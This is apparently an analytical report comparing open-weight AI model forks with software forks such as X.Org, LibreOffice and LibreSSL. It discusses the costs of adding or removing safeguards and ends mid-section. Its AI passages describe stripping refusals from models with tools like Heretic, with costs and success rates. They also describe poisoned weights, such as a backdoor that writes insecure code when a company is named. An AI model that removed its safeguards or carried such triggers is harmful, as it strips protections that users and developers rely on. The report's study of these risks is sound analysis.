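A fork's maker cannot filter the pre-training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, without training a new model. That is now affordable at very small sizes, though a model that small cannot replace gpt-oss-120b. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a small lab trained a model with about two billion weights on gaming graphics cards for under $5,090.

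Forks also benefit from the software support that developers provide at launch. OpenAI published reference code for gpt-oss and instructions for its unusual chat format, and compressed the weights so the smaller model would run in 16 gigabytes of memory. A fork with the same structure can use the same programs. Fork makers can still lose parts of a model when they convert it, as Young did when his modified copies of a small Qwen model were missing 15 blocks of the original's weights.

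A fork does not inherit the developer's reputation and test results in the same way. OpenAI's safety results describe the weights it tested, so they stop being reliable once someone changes those weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* finds that most accounts hosting modified models seem to belong to individuals or small teams, and that makers often don't identify themselves. A hobbyist may not care, but a bank would want to know who is responsible for the model and whom to contact when it fails.

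### Why is it harder to add safeguards?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's claim to have removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release is plausible, given Young's timings, but it does not show how well the result worked. In Young's tests, one method left the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 refusing about as often as before, though someone removing safeguards can try another method.

Anyone who adds safeguards has to show that they work against people trying to defeat them. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with forbidden requests and jailbreaks. It also trained private versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what an attacker could achieve. An internal safety group reviewed the results, outside experts criticised the method, and OpenAI published the recommendations it had adopted and those it had rejected. According to The Irish Times,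 AI companies have spent millions of dollars on their models' guardrails.

Smaller tests can easily mislead. When Young repeated the removal procedure from a different random starting point on two small models, the share of harmful requests the models refused changed in all ten cases. The median change was 9.4 percentage points and the largest was 25.2. A maker who ran the test once could have reported a success that was mostly due to chance.

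How well protected a model appears also depends on the attack. After attacks with the simpler methods, Olmo 3.1 still refused 37 percentage points more of the requests than its predecessor did, but there was no such improvement with Young's more elaborate method. He also cites a study of versions of Llama-3.1-8B hardened against retraining. A different kind of modification still succeeded on them 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% on the unprotected model.

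Young recommends that anyone who audits such safeguards use at least two kinds of attack, run each at least twice, take the test requests from more than one source, and have two automatic judges score the answers. He also recommends that people then check about 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree, though he did not do this human check himself.

The computing for such an audit is cheap. Young's 31 timed searches took 18.1 hours on one chip, which would cost about $36 at $2 an hour. Skilled people are scarce, and the audit needs them to choose the attacks, read the answers and notice when a judge is wrong. Hermes 4's report lists nine authors, whereas a typical fork has one maker, who may lose interest. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that one individual who made many of the most popular quantised models has already become much less active.

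Loss of general ability seems to be less of an obstacle. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that changing how refusals were constructed in a model's safety training made a negligible difference on six general tests. This is consistent with RealSafe-R1, whose main problem was refusing harmless questions.

New releases widen the gap between adding and removing safeguards. When a developer publishes a better model, someone who removes safeguards can usually run the same tool again, though Young's results show that it won't work equally well every time. Someone who adds safeguards has to repeat the training and tests. Even well-resourced independent teams fall behind. In August 2025, the two larger Hermes 4 models still started from Llama 3.1, which Hermes 3 had used a year earlier.

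### Does removing safeguards make a model worse?

Removing refusals usually does too little damage to a model's general knowledge for users to notice, so such damage is unlikely to explain why most of them stay with the original. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives scores before and after removal for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Four scored slightly higher afterward. The largest fall was from 74.7% to 72.6%, and some of that could be chance on a test of this length.

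*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compares three tools for removing refusals, using tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense on three models. In seven of the nine combinations of tool and model, the average score changed by less than one percentage point. In the worst result, Heretic cut Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics score from 70.9% to 52.1%. The other two tools barely affected that score, so the drop came from a bad match between tool and model, and removing refusals does not have to cause it.

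Young's results for newer models are similar. Most losses were small, but one variant of a method lowered the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4's score on a programming test by 53 percentage points. He also tested forks published by other people, and for two of the newer models, these forks refused much less than his own versions and lost little ability. Fork makers probably try several versions and publish the best, in which case a study's average results would overstate the damage in popular forks.

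Harder tests show more damage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that four reasoning models generally did worse after the change on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and hard reasoning problems. It attributes the decline to refusals and general ability being partly entangled in the weights.

The effect on adoption therefore depends on what people use the model for. People who write fiction or summarise documents may never notice a difference, but those who chose an open-weight model for its mathematics or programming have a good reason to keep the original.

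### The size barrier

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the most common size for a modified language model is about 8.1 billion weights, with around 1,750 repositories of that size. At 16 bits per weight, such a model fits on a good gaming graphics card. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, about 200 times as many as the typical modified model.

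Like many large models, V4-Pro is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its weights (49 billion) for each token. That saves computing but not much memory, because the next token may need different weights, so all of them have to be ready. Even at 4 bits per weight, V4-Pro would take up about 800 gigabytes.

| Model | Weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | One 24 GB gaming card to fine-tune (estimate) |
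| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 16 GB of memory to run |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | One 80 GB data-centre chip to run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | A server with 512 GB of accelerator memory, in one test |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 192 data-centre chips to fine-tune |

The estimate for Gemma comes from *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a medical study whose researchers used a larger card but calculated that a 24-gigabyte one would be enough. An individual can also afford to modify a medium-sized model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200 in 2024. Even a specialist group, Nous Research, had trouble with 405 billion weights. While training its largest Hermes 3 model, it had to keep some of the weights in slower memory, which it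 estimates reduced efficiency by 45%.

Larger models are also harder to test. Sokhansanj ran all 25 models in his study on a single rented machine with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory, which could not hold V4-Pro at any usual precision. The largest models in Young's study have 32 billion weights, a fiftieth of V4-Pro's total. The reassuring results about general ability therefore come mostly from much smaller models and may not apply to the largest ones.

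Hosting costs favour models that already have many users. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measures the speed of one server running the smaller V4 model. The server produced about 89 tokens a second with one user and 1,327 in total with 64 users at once. The hardware costs roughly the same either way, so a host that set aside an identical server for a little-used fork could pay up to 15 times as much per token as it pays for the original. If the fork were an adapter, the host might be able to run it on the same server as the original and avoid much of that cost.

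Volunteer forks therefore compete mainly among models small enough to run at home, because those forks don't need a host. A fork of one of the largest models usually needs a company behind it, as the full-size forks of DeepSeek-R1 had. People who want the most capable open-weight model will mostly find the original on offer, even if they dislike its refusals.

### Who pays for forks?

Rented chips have almost closed the gap in computing between small forks and the original developer. At $2 an hour, removing refusals from a medium-sized model costs between 60 cents and $3, and the training run for Hermes 3 8B would cost about $300. Hermes 4 14B would cost roughly $9,000 and the 405-billion-weight version $143,000, though both figures are probably too low because B200 chips rent for more than $2 an hour.

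A company can also pay for a fork, as Venice.ai did when it commissioned one from Eric Hartford. But anyone can use the result. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of Venice's fork, and people who run those copies at home pay Venice nothing. Venice can still earn money from customers who would rather not run a model themselves. At its price of $0.20 per million input tokens, it would have to process 45 billion input tokens to recover $9,000, ignoring what it charges for output and what it spends on servers.

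Investors sometimes fund software that every fork can use. Two well-known Silicon Valley investors support the company behind llama.cpp, a program that runs quantised models on ordinary computers. Llama.cpp makes forks much easier to run, but it does the same for the original models, so it gives forks no advantage.

Forks with added safeguards have fewer ways to earn money. Their natural customers are businesses, which can instead buy a filter or pay the original developer for a hosted model with protections already in place. A grant could cover the missing work on a small model, since the computing is cheap and the main expense would be a few months of skilled testing. But the grant would have to be renewed for each new base model. Researchers can usually publish a paper about a new safety method, but they get little credit for applying an existing method to a new model, and grant-makers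 may be just as uninterested in that work.

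## What became of software forks?

Most software forks never attract many users. Those that replaced the original usually did so after its owner had stopped working on the program, changed its licence or fallen out with the people who wrote it. Forks made mainly for security or privacy have done less well. The best-documented example is LibreSSL, which several operating systems adopted after a famous security flaw in the original. By early 2021, the main Linux distributions that had tried LibreSSL had returned to the original.

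### The fate of 220 well-known forks

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, looked for every significant fork in the history of free software, counting a fork as significant if the English Wikipedia mentioned it. In August 2011 they searched the site for "software fork", went through about 1,500 pages by hand and found 220 forks. These were hard forks, which develop independently of the original, and each had a new name, its own copy of the code, its own website and tools, and a separate group of developers.

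The most common reason for forking was technical (60 forks), usually because the main developers had refused a feature. Another 44 forks took over projects whose developers had stopped or seemed about to stop. In 29 cases people wanted the community to have more say, and the remaining reasons included licences, company strategy and personal quarrels. The categories overlap. Carrier, for example, split from the chat program Pidgin because Pidgin's developers would not let users resize the text box by hand. The researchers classed this as a technical reason, but found that the dispute was about more than the text box.

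They then checked which projects were still in development, and give an outcome for 218 of the forks:

| Outcome | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects still in development | 95 | 43.6% |
| Only the fork still in development | 65 | 29.8% |
| Only the original still in development | 30 | 13.8% |
| Neither still in development | 19 | 8.7% |
| Fork and original merged again | 7 | 3.2% |
| Other | 2 | 0.9% |

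This result contradicted the software writer David Wheeler, who had supposed that most forks die. It is less encouraging for forks than it looks, because 44 of the 65 forks that outlived their originals had taken over abandoned or failing projects. When the original's developers meant to carry on, 21 forks outlived the original and 30 died first. By far the most common result was that both continued.

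The study also measured development, not use. It counted a project as active if anyone had worked on it since mid-2010, so its table does not distinguish a fork with a single programmer from one with a million users.

### Hard forks on GitHub

When most of those 220 forks began, starting one took some determination. The founders had to set up a website and find a name, and other programmers tended to disapprove because a fork split the community and duplicated work. GitHub, which opened in 2008, let users fork a project by clicking a button. Most people who click it want to propose a change to the original or just keep a copy.

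For *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (2020), Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner wrote a program to find the hard forks among GitHub's 47 million forks. It first selected 63,314 candidates with at least one sign of independence, such as a changed name, a hundred changes of their own or more than a year of activity. It then discarded coursework, forks with fewer than three stars, forks that had sent much of their work back to the original, and several other kinds. This left 15,306, about one fork in 3,000. When the researchers checked 300 of these by hand, 14 seemed to be mistakes.

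| Original when the fork began | What happened | Hard forks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Fork outlasted the original | 7,280 | 47.6% |
| Active | Fork did not outlast the original | 6,251 | 40.8% |
| Active | Both remained active | 723 | 4.7% |
| Inactive | Fork stayed active for more than six months | 632 | 4.1% |
| Inactive | Fork stopped within six months | 420 | 2.7% |

Both projects survived in 44% of the Wikipedia cases but only about 5% of the GitHub ones. (Zhou and colleagues swap two of the older Wikipedia study's percentages, so their summary wrongly reports that more forks than originals died.) The difference is largely due to the kind of project, since a program with a Wikipedia article usually has several developers, while a GitHub project with three stars may have only one, who stops maintaining it after changing jobs. Only about 36% of the GitHub hard forks had changed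 their name, so most of them would not have counted as forks under the Wikipedia study's definition.

A fork can outlast the original without taking its users. Many of the 7,280 forks may simply have had an owner who kept working for longer on a project that few people used.

Many owners weren't trying to compete with the original project. The researchers interviewed 18 developers, mostly owners of hard forks, and more than half said they had first meant to contribute to the original. They forked it when its maintainers ignored them or rejected their changes. One described his fork as a "light version" for a different group of users. About 7% of the developers invited agreed to be interviewed, and those whose forks were no longer active were less likely to be among them.

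After the split, the two projects seldom exchange changes. Only about 16% of the hard forks ever did so. Rocha and Businge (2022), in *Blockchain-Oriented Software Variant Forks*, cite an earlier study in which about 11% of 10,979 pairs had shared code. Wilson (2023), in *Reuse and Maintenance Among Divergent Forks*, summarises further work that reached much the same conclusion. Several developers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed wanted to exchange changes but found it too hard once the code had diverged. This can waste effort. Marlin, a program that controls 3D printers, fixed one fault two years after its own fork had fixed it.

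### Survivorship bias

A list of forks drawn from Wikipedia leaves out those that nobody noticed. If a thousand people fork a program and one fork becomes famous, the list will include only that success. This survivorship bias affects any argument that starts from well-known forks.

The forks of abandoned projects show how large the effect can be. In the tables of Robles and González-Barahona, all 44 of them outlived the original and none had failed. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) instead started with failed projects. They found 104 among the 5,000 projects with the most stars on GitHub, then looked for each one's most popular fork.

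The median project had 400 forks, but for three quarters of the projects, even the most popular fork had no more than 13 stars. One exception was an audio player whose fork had 1,080 stars and 70 contributors. Another was a programming tool for Android, which Google had forked and was using internally, with 6,178 stars.

| Study | Starting point | Test of success | Successful revivals |
|---|---|---|---|
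| Robles and González-Barahona | Forks mentioned on Wikipedia | Fork outlived the original | 44 of 44 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GitHub hard forks with at least three stars | Fork active for more than six months | 632 of 1,052 (60%) |
| Coelho and Valente | Popular projects that had failed | Fork with over 1,000 stars | 2 of 104 (2%) |

The success rates of 100% and 2% aren't directly comparable because they are based on different tests of success. Reaching a thousand stars is much harder than staying active for six months. Coelho and Valente's sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because a project that new developers had rescued under its old name would not count as failed. In 27 of the 104 cases, the project had lost to a stronger competitor, so its users already had a better alternative than a fork.

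Still, their sample is the closest to the situation of someone making a fork, who can't yet know how it will turn out. The original programs were popular and had no maintainer, so they should have been easy to replace, but hardly any of the forks attracted a following.

### Forks that displaced or rivalled the original

X.Org is a famous example of a successful fork. It replaced XFree86, the software that displayed windows on most Linux computers. Other developers forked XFree86 when its leaders moved to a licence that was incompatible with the GPL, a widely used free-software licence. According to Zhou and colleagues, most developers and users quickly adopted X.Org, and XFree86's core team disbanded soon afterwards. Few users had to decide anything, because the people who put together Linux distributions replaced XFree86 with X.Org.

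LibreOffice was forked from the office suite OpenOffice.org in 2010, after Oracle bought Sun, the suite's owner. Robles and González-Barahona classify it as a fork made by a community that distrusted a company's commercial plans. Many of the outside developers left together, and the big Linux distributions made LibreOffice their default office suite within about a year. Oracle then gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that looks after open-source projects. Apache still publishes it, and it still has users on Windows, where no distribution chose an office suite for them and the old name is familiar.

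Two more recent forks followed licence changes. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, introduced terms that stopped cloud companies from freely selling it as a service. Within days, several long-standing Redis contributors started Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Amazon and Google later offered Valkey to their cloud customers, and some Linux distributions replaced Redis with it. Cloud companies largely determine which database program their customers run, because they choose which ones to offer.

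OpenTofu, a fork of the cloud server setup program Terraform, is a serious rival to the original but has a smaller following. It began after HashiCorp restricted Terraform's licence in August 2023 so that competitors could not build on new versions. Several companies whose products depended on Terraform paid programmers to work on the fork. But most of Terraform's main developers were HashiCorp employees and stayed with the company. Most users had no pressing reason to switch, because a company that used Terraform for its own servers could carry on as before.

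A fork can also succeed by merging back into the original project. In late 2014, some developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, grew tired of slow releases and one company's control over the project. They released their own version, io.js, and most of the active contributors worked on it. In 2015 the two projects merged under a new independent foundation, and the next major version of Node.js was based largely on io.js. The io.js developers got nearly everything they wanted, even though almost nobody uses io.js today.

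Such reunions are rare (7 of the 218 forks above), and they often mean that one side discards its code. EGCS, a fork of the GNU project's compiler, GCC, was technically better than the original, so the GNU project adopted it as the official GCC and dropped the old code. Linux developers also forked the GNU C library, which almost every program on a Linux system uses, but they returned to the original after the GNU developers improved it. The GNU developers could not merge the fork's changes because nobody could establish who had written them, and the GNU project was strict about copyright.

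### LibreSSL

Unlike those forks, LibreSSL was created mainly to make the software safer, which makes it the closest parallel to a fork with added safeguards.

OpenSSL is a library of functions that other programs call to encrypt their connections. On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) names a lack of resources as one possible cause. Thousands of companies relied on OpenSSL, but few had paid for its upkeep.

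The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strict approach to security, started going through OpenSSL's code. bit-tech's *OpenSSL forked into LibreSSL* reports that they found "temporary" compatibility code more than a decade old and a shortcut that fed the server's private key into the random number generator, where a plug-in could have read it. They decided they could not trust OpenSSL and announced a fork.

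About six weeks into work on LibreSSL, a fork of OpenSSL, the Internet Society (2014) reported that most of the developers' changes removed support for old platforms or made the code easier to follow. The developers also promised that programs written for OpenSSL would work with LibreSSL. They were supporting OpenBSD first and planned to add other Unix-like systems later.

OpenSSL, the original project, got help almost as fast. On 24 April, 17 days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, an industry-funded non-profit, announced a fund for widely used but neglected software. By the end of May the fund had 17 corporate backers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and $5.4 million to spend across several projects. The Linux Foundation (2014) said the fund would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and for outside experts to audit the code.

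The backers did not object to OpenBSD itself, since they funded OpenSSH, another OpenBSD program, in the same round. They presumably thought that repairing a widely used library would be cheaper than persuading everyone to replace it.

#### Who adopted it

OpenBSD made LibreSSL its default encryption library. IANIX's *LibreSSL Usage & Deployment* records its adoption by DragonFly BSD, a related system, in September 2016, the Linux distribution Alpine in December 2016, and Apple's macOS High Sierra in September 2017. Void Linux also switched, mainly because of Heartbleed, and Gentoo, another Linux distribution, offered LibreSSL as an option.

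For about three years this must have looked like slow progress. Then Alpine went back to OpenSSL in January 2019, about two years after leaving it. Gentoo ended official support for LibreSSL on 1 February 2021, and Void switched back to OpenSSL that March. In *LibreSSL languishes on Linux*, published on the Linux news site LWN, corbet (2021) wrote that it was starting to look as though LibreSSL might never catch on among Linux distributions.

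#### Why the distributions went back

A distribution is a collection of thousands of programs that its maintainers prepare to work together, and most programs that need encryption are written to use OpenSSL. If one of them calls a function that LibreSSL lacks, a maintainer has to patch the program's code and may have to revise the patch for each new version. Void Linux's *Switching back to OpenSSL* (2021) gives the example of Qt, a toolkit that many graphical programs use. Void had to patch Qt 5 heavily, and the newly released Qt 6 was going to need the same work, with no chance that Qt's developers would accept the changes. Users had also reported connection problems with OpenVPN, a program for private networks, and Void had to build it with a third library that supported fewer of OpenVPN's features.

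The patches were tedious and risky, because a mistake in encryption code can create a security hole. Void's maintainers believed they had avoided creating any, but only with great effort.

LibreSSL worked out worse on Gentoo. Górny (2021) explained in *LibreSSL support discontinued* that the early problems came from programs that used old and insecure OpenSSL functions, so fixing them did some good. Later problems arose because LibreSSL lacked newer functions but was presented as compatible with versions of OpenSSL that had them. People had chosen LibreSSL for safety, but Gentoo often had to delay security fixes until somebody had adapted them, and some faults got through and broke working systems.

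LibreSSL's developers had promised compatibility, but one of them later admitted in *libressl* that the result had been "hit and miss". Part of the incompatibility was deliberate, because the developers removed functions they considered dangerous. They argued that programs that depended on these functions could usually be fixed to do things a better way. That may well be right, but the work of fixing them fell on distributions that had thousands of other programs to maintain.

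The LibreSSL fork was also slower to add new features. OpenSSL added support for TLS 1.3, a major revision of the standard for secure connections, in September 2018. LibreSSL had initial support in May 2020 and full support that October, but it did not offer OpenSSL's own TLS 1.3 functions, which some programs used, until September 2021.

LibreSSL changed more slowly than OpenSSL mainly because it had fewer developers. Packt's *Comparing OpenSSL with LibreSSL* counts 36 developers who made about 1,500 changes to LibreSSL between the end of 2018 and the beginning of 2021, and 276 who made over 5,000 changes to OpenSSL. The average LibreSSL developer made more than twice as many changes as the average OpenSSL developer. Oracle, Red Hat and IBM also contributed to OpenSSL.

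Meanwhile, the original reasons for switching to LibreSSL no longer held. Hanno Böck, who thought he was the first person to build Gentoo with LibreSSL, supported dropping it. Böck (2020), in *Discontinuing LibreSSL support?*, told Gentoo's developers that OpenSSL had since made nearly all the improvements LibreSSL originally stood for, such as making the code consistent and removing dead parts. Górny agreed that the original reasons no longer applied. Both distributions still liked libtls, a simpler set of functions that programmers find hard to misuse, which only LibreSSL had. They packaged a version of it that runs on top of OpenSSL, so their users could have libtls without installing LibreSSL.

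Each departure also left more patching work for the distributions that stayed. Void gave the loss of other distributions as a reason for leaving, since fewer people remained to share that work.

#### How much use does it have now?

The most recent evidence comes from users of curl, a data transfer program that can work with many encryption libraries. Stenberg (2025) surveyed them in May and June and got 1,140 responses. OpenSSL was so far ahead that he drew a second graph without it to make the others visible. He warns that some people who use a fork probably ticked OpenSSL by mistake. Respondents were also self-selected, and 96% of them used curl on Linux, where LibreSSL is weakest. Even so, mistaken answers alone are unlikely to explain such a large lead.

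The survey also can't count people who have LibreSSL without knowing it, such as Mac owners. By including it in macOS, Apple probably put LibreSSL on far more computers than all the Linux distributions that tried it, though that doesn't mean many programs use it.

OpenBSD still relies on LibreSSL, and public criticism from the fork's developers may have pushed OpenSSL to clean up, so calling the fork a failure would be too harsh. The effect of that criticism is hard to judge because Heartbleed had already brought OpenSSL money and attention.

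Google also forked OpenSSL in 2014, and it uses its fork, BoringSSL, in Android and elsewhere. It didn't need to persuade distributions to adopt BoringSSL, since it controls many of the programs that call the library and can change them when the library changes. OpenBSD has similar control within its own system, which helps explain why LibreSSL has lasted there.

### Forks that remove tracking

VSCodium and ungoogled-chromium each remove something that the developer included and some users dislike. Microsoft publishes the source code of Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, but the version it offers for download sends Microsoft data on how people use it. VSCodium is the same program without that reporting. Ungoogled-chromium removes the connections to Google's services from Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.

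Both are soft forks, which keep importing the original's updates and maintain only a small set of changes. This takes far less work than running a rival project, and users don't have to choose between privacy and new features. Zhou and colleagues interviewed one developer who had made over 1,500 changes of his own but still said, "I would not consider it independent", because he relied on the original's improvements.

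Users of these forks give up some convenience. Microsoft's terms reserve its catalogue of extensions for its own products, so VSCodium relies on a separate catalogue, and some of Microsoft's own extensions don't work with it. Ungoogled-chromium doesn't normally update itself, and installing extensions takes extra steps. Someone who only wants less tracking can instead spend a minute turning off most of the reporting in Visual Studio Code's settings.

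Neither fork has a reliable user count, because their makers removed the reporting that would supply one and most websites can't distinguish ungoogled-chromium from Chrome. Chrome is the most widely used browser in the world, and Visual Studio Code has led Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers by a wide margin for years. Nothing suggests that either fork has come close to its original in popularity. Both have still lasted for years, because a soft fork can survive with few users as long as somebody keeps applying the changes.

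### When does a fork win?

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases: a strong reason for users to leave the original, developers who move to the fork, money to keep them working, inclusion by default in systems people already use, and ease of switching. Whether these conditions also apply to AI models is a separate question. The table omits ease of switching because it is harder to sum up in a word or two.

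| Fork | Reason to leave | Did developers move? | Who pays for the work | Default place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.Org | New licence | Most | Companies and volunteers | Linux distributions | Replaced the original |
| LibreOffice | Distrust of the owner | Many | Companies and donors | Linux distributions | Overtook the original on Linux |
| Valkey | New licence | Several leading ones | Cloud companies | Cloud services, some distributions | Strong rival |
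| OpenTofu | New licence, mainly for competitors | Few | Competing companies | None comparable | Smaller rival |
| io.js | Slow releases, one company's control | Most of the active ones | Companies and volunteers | None | Became the basis of the original |
| LibreSSL | Heartbleed, until OpenSSL improved | No | Volunteers and donors | OpenBSD and macOS; lost on Linux | Small share outside those systems |
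| VSCodium | Tracking | No | Volunteers | None comparable | Small following |

These are famous forks, so the table has the same bias as the Wikipedia list. It can show what the successful forks had in common, but not how many forks had the same advantages and failed. The larger studies can't show this either, because none of them recorded who paid for a fork or which distributions adopted it. In 2012 Robles and González-Barahona suggested that future research look at where the key developers go after a split.

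With that caution, the cases differ most clearly in whether developers left the original project for the fork. X.Org, LibreOffice, Valkey and io.js each took a large share of the original project's developers, or its leading ones. LibreSSL's developers came from OpenBSD, and OpenSSL lost nobody and then gained two full-time developers paid by the new fund.

Paid staff can take the place of those developers. Google made BoringSSL with its own engineers, and the companies behind OpenTofu hired theirs. But the funding has to continue, and it usually comes from a business that needs the fork for its own products. A fork whose only purpose is to be safer would benefit many potential users a little, but few of their businesses would depend on it. After the Heartbleed bug, the companies that were willing to pay for safer encryption funded the original project, OpenSSL.

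When a distribution makes a fork its default, the fork gains users who would never have chosen it themselves. This probably accounts for most of X.Org's users and many of LibreOffice's on Linux. Alpine and Void made LibreSSL their default but later reversed the decision because their own maintainers were doing the extra work of supporting it. A fork seems to remain the default only where it is no harder for the distribution to maintain than the original.

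What became of a fork depended mostly on how well it worked with the software around it. X.Org and Valkey began as near copies of programs that people already used, so very little else had to change. LibreSSL also began as a near copy of OpenSSL, but its developers deliberately diverged from it because they couldn't remove the dangerous parts and stay compatible with programs that depended on them. A fork that adds a feature has less of this problem because it can leave the existing functions unchanged.

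The reason for leaving the original project also matters, but less than the makers of forks tend to hope. Heartbleed was about as strong a reason as a security fork could have, yet most distributions didn't switch. Most Visual Studio Code users also stayed despite its tracking, which they either don't mind or can switch off. New licences were more effective at getting users to switch because they could stop a company from doing business as before, and the company couldn't avoid them by changing a setting.

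The original project can also remove the reason to leave, but a lot then depends on timing. OpenSSL had new backers less than three weeks after Heartbleed became public, before any Linux distribution had moved to LibreSSL. Redis returned to offering an open-source licence in May 2025, more than a year after Valkey began. By then the cloud companies had set up their own Valkey services and were moving customers to them, so they had little reason to switch back.

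## How does forking a model differ from forking code?

The maintainers of a code fork can keep importing improvements from the original, but the maker of a model fork has to remake the fork for every new release. Users, however, can try or abandon a model fork much more easily than most software forks. Both differences arise because nobody can read or edit a model's weights line by line.

Forking a program means copying its source code, the text that programmers wrote, usually along with the project's history and build instructions. Someone who forks an open-weight model usually gets only the weights. This is a bit like getting a finished program without its source code, except that further training can still change the weights fairly cheaply.

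Changes to a model are also harder to locate than changes to code. A programmer who adds a parental lock to a chat application might write 200 new lines and leave the existing 50,000 unchanged. Fine-tuning Heron, Alder's hypothetical chat model, may change all eight billion weights slightly, and the maker usually can't identify which ones produce the new behaviour.

### Can anyone check what changed?

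A programmer who doubts that VSCodium turns off Microsoft's telemetry can read the code. Most users never do this, but they benefit from people who do, such as the OpenBSD developers who reviewed OpenSSL's code.

Comparing a fork of Heron with the original produces a list of billions of small numerical differences. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) point out in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* that careful reading of source code reveals roughly how a program came about, but weights can't be read this way. A sceptical user has to question the fork, and its answers reveal little about how it would respond to questions nobody thought to ask. According to *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a system for tracking changes to models, testing every change in a model's output would be intractable. In the worst case, it would require running the model on every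 kind of input it might receive.

This allows deliberate tampering. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) lists poisoned weights, poisoned training data and malware that hides in the weights and assembles itself when the model runs. A poisoned fork could pass every ordinary test and still write insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular company.

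Upstream releases have the same problem, since nobody can read Alder's weights either. People therefore have to rely on the maker's reputation, which favours the original developer.

### One change over three releases

Suppose a volunteer called Ines maintains two forks of Alder's work. One adds a parental lock to Perch, Alder's open-source chat application. The other makes Heron more reliable at refusing to write scam messages.

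| Alder's release | Fork of the application | Fork of the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ines writes 200 lines of code | She trains Heron on 5,000 examples and tests it on 1,000 requests |
| Second | Her software merges Alder's changes automatically, except in one file, where she corrects 12 lines | She repeats the training on Heron 2, finds that it refuses too many harmless requests, adds 400 examples and trains it again |
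| Third | Alder has redesigned the settings screen, so she rewrites half of the lock | Heron 3 has 30 billion weights and no longer fits on her graphics card, so she rents a bigger one, adjusts the training and repeats the tests |

Ines tracks changes to the application with Git, as most programmers do. Git combines her edits with Alder's unless they have changed the same lines, in which case it reports a conflict and she decides what to keep. A merge without conflicts can still break something, so she also has to test the application. But a small change to a rarely edited part of a program may need little attention for years.

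Merging doesn't work for the model. Alder trained Heron 2 further, so nearly every weight is different. If Ines copied the weights of her old fork over Heron 2, she would get her old fork back, without any of Alder's improvements.

After three releases, the application fork is still a single project with a continuous history, while the model fork has become three separate models, two of them based on outdated versions of Heron. The lasting parts of her work are the 5,400 examples, the test questions and the training program. These are small and human-readable, and somebody else could use them on Heron 4 or a competitor's model if she lost interest. Alder could also add the examples to its own training, which might make her fork unnecessary.

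The same is true of removing safeguards. The automated tool Heretic will probably outlast most of the forks people have made with it. But having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will reuse it, as Perplexity's and Microsoft's forks of DeepSeek-R1 suggest.

### Adding an old change to new weights

Ines may sometimes be able to avoid retraining. She can subtract the original weights from those of her fork, which leaves only the effect of her training, and add the result to the new release:

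$$\text{new fork} = \text{new weights} + (\text{tuned weights} - \text{base weights})$$

For example, if one of Heron's weights is 0.50 and her safety training raised it to 0.53, the difference is 0.03. If the same weight is 0.46 in Heron 2, she makes it 0.49. A computer can do this for all eight billion weights without any training. Adding the differences helps only if each weight has roughly the same function in both models.

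Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this on two versions of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights. They took the difference between the chat version and the base version of Llama 3.0 and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage scores:

| Test | Llama 3.0 chat | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus difference | Llama 3.1 chat |
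|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| School science (ARC) | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The addition turned a base model into a capable chat model without any training. But the result was only about as good as the old chat model, except at following instructions. The two base models had nearly equal scores, so most of the improvement in Llama 3.1's chat version must have come from Meta's new post-training, which this method leaves out.

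A second experiment is closer to what fork makers do, because it started from finished chat models. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each resulting change in weights to the Llama 3.1 chat model. On a multilingual knowledge test, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the older fine-tune. The Malagasy score rose from 27.6% to 32.3%, slightly above the older fine-tune's 30.8%. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 already outscored the older fine-tune, and adding the change lowered its score from 33.0% to 32.3%. These results suggest that an old change is worth carrying over only if the new release still lacks the improvement.

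#### When it fails

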